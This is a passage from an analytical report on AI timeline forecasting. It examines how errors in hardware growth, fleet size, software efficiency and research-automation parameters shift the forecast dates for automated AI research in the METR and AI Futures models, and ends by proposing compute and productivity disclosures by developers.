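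A small error in the assumed growth rate becomes a large error in estimated capacity within a few years. A forecaster who assumes 3.3-fold annual growth when the true rate is 2.5-fold will overestimate capacity by about a third after one year, by a factor of two after two and a half years and by a factor of three after four. Epoch AI has published both rates. Its 90 per cent interval for the higher one runs from 2.7 to 4.1, and after four years the top of that interval gives more than five times as much capacity as the bottom.

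Growth estimates can be accurate even when the estimates of fleet size are not. If OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other building systems, its fleet was smaller than Epoch AI estimates in both 2024 and 2025. The estimated 4.5-fold growth between those years would barely change, because the same error would affect both years.

The estimates for DeepMind are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024 (90 per cent interval: 214,000 to 775,000) and 1.58 million a year later, which implies 3.8-fold growth. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the interval for growth would run from about 1.7-fold to 8.3-fold. The two estimates probably share some errors, so the true interval should be narrower, but DeepMind's growth is still too uncertain to extrapolate for several years.

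### Uncertainty about the models

Even perfect data on hardware would not show how much research depends on it. If a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort by a factor of between 2.5 (today) and 4.5 (with unlimited coding labour), a 1.9-fold error in experiment compute causes only a 1.3- to 1.5-fold error in research effort.

The current rate of software progress is at least as uncertain. The Llama and Qwen test by Whitfill and colleagues is consistent with software efficiency growing either threefold or tenfold a year, and efficiency would double about twice as often at the higher rate.

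The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, is even more difficult to measure, because it requires a history of both software progress and research effort. METR's simpler timelines model uses values from 0.3 to 1. In the long run, and without automation, the same growth in experiment compute makes software grow 3.3 times as fast if β is 0.3 as it does if β is 1. By comparison, raising the growth of experiment compute from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year makes software grow only 1.3 times as fast.

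### Which inputs move the dates

METR tested its model by changing one input at a time and drawing the others from their ranges. Two inputs had the most effect on the date when AI research becomes 99 per cent automated. One was β, although even a β of 0.9 delayed the date only to 2034, compared with a median of late 2032. The other was the growth in effective compute needed to raise automation from 50 to 73 per cent of research tasks, which METR puts at between 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

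The relative weight of labour and compute had little effect on the estimates. In the model, automation quickly increases labour and new chips quickly increase compute, so research speeds up whichever one gets more weight. The result therefore can't be applied to a developer whose hardware is fixed, because the weight on compute is crucial in that case.

METR's analysis also doesn't show how much hardware growth matters, because every simulation has compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. A simplified calculation with METR's inputs gives a rough estimate of the effect. If AI can now automate 37.5 per cent of research tasks, the middle of METR's range, and the speed of automation is also in the middle of its range, reaching 99 per cent takes about two million times as much effective compute. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold,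 that takes 5.8 years.

If compute grows 3.3-fold instead, it takes 5.2 years, or seven months less. If software also speeds up in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the reduction is 16 months. Across METR's range for the speed of automation, the result varies from 3.0 to 8.5 years. The calculation leaves out the changes in the pace of software progress that METR's full model includes, so the differences between these results are more useful than the dates.

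The table combines these results with published ones from other models:

| Input | Change | Shift in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Whether time horizons double faster as they get longer (AI Futures Model) | Different settings of one parameter | 21 years (2028 to 2049) |
| Speed of automation (simplified calculation) | METR's full range | 5.5 years |
| Compute growth from about 2028 (Whitfill and colleagues) | Slowdown instead of the old trend | 4 years for one-month tasks |
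| How quickly ideas get harder to find (METR) | β of 0.9 | 1 to 2 years |
| Compute growth throughout (simplified calculation) | 3.3-fold instead of 2.5-fold a year | 7 to 16 months |
| Current amount of compute (simplified calculation) | Twofold error | up to 3 months |

The last shift is smaller than the nine months given earlier because software growth also helps close the gap. The ranking is rough, since the models forecast different milestones and the changes are not equally likely. Hardware growth ranks high for Whitfill and colleagues partly because their model has no other source of progress. A slowdown that lasts for years also matters much more than a moderate error in the growth rate.

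METR's researcher considers the 21-year range in the first row a reason to distrust time horizons, which he thinks are too poorly defined to settle that parameter. Kokotajlo reported a similar sensitivity in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. With his settings, replacing ever-faster doublings with steady ones delayed the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or only to 2030 if the steady doublings came every four months, the recent pace. The model's developers say that data support only some of its 33 parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

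Hardware assumptions matter more after coding is automated. The reader who summarised the model's equations found that the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. He also listed other assumptions that could stretch that period beyond six and a half years, including how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute and how fast it could go with unlimited coding labour. Both describe how much a shortage of chips limits research, and the model's estimates of them rely largely on researchers' guesses.

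### Disclosures that would help most

The FLOP a developer spent on experiments in a year could replace the five-factor chain. Developers can measure this, since they schedule the jobs. If they published only the split of their compute and its utilisation, outsiders would still have to estimate the fleet, but the combined error in the example would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Publishing only the size of the fleet would lower it only to 1.7. Larsen and Dean propose audited figures that would cover the split, but these figures would need to separate experiments from other research uses and include utilisation.

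Figures for several past years would be much more useful than figures for one year, because they would show how fast experiment compute has grown. That would help researchers estimate both β and the elasticity of substitution. Companies would have to apply the same job categories to every year, because a change of definition partway through would distort these estimates a lot, even though a consistent classification error would affect them little.

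Forecast dates depend even more on how much research AI can already automate and how quickly that share rises. METR suggests repeating AI productivity studies over time, and giving older models the tasks people now use newer ones for. It also suggests analysing records of real work by coding agents, and separately checking how difficult each task was and whether the agent succeeded. Developers hold most of those records, and outsiders would need access to records of failed and abandoned tasks as well as successful ones.

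Developers could also measure software progress directly by training small models with their methods from each of the past few years and comparing how much compute each model needs to reach the same performance. This would take little compute, but it could understate progress at the frontier, where Gundlach and colleagues found that newer methods bring larger gains. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show how much the result depends on scale.
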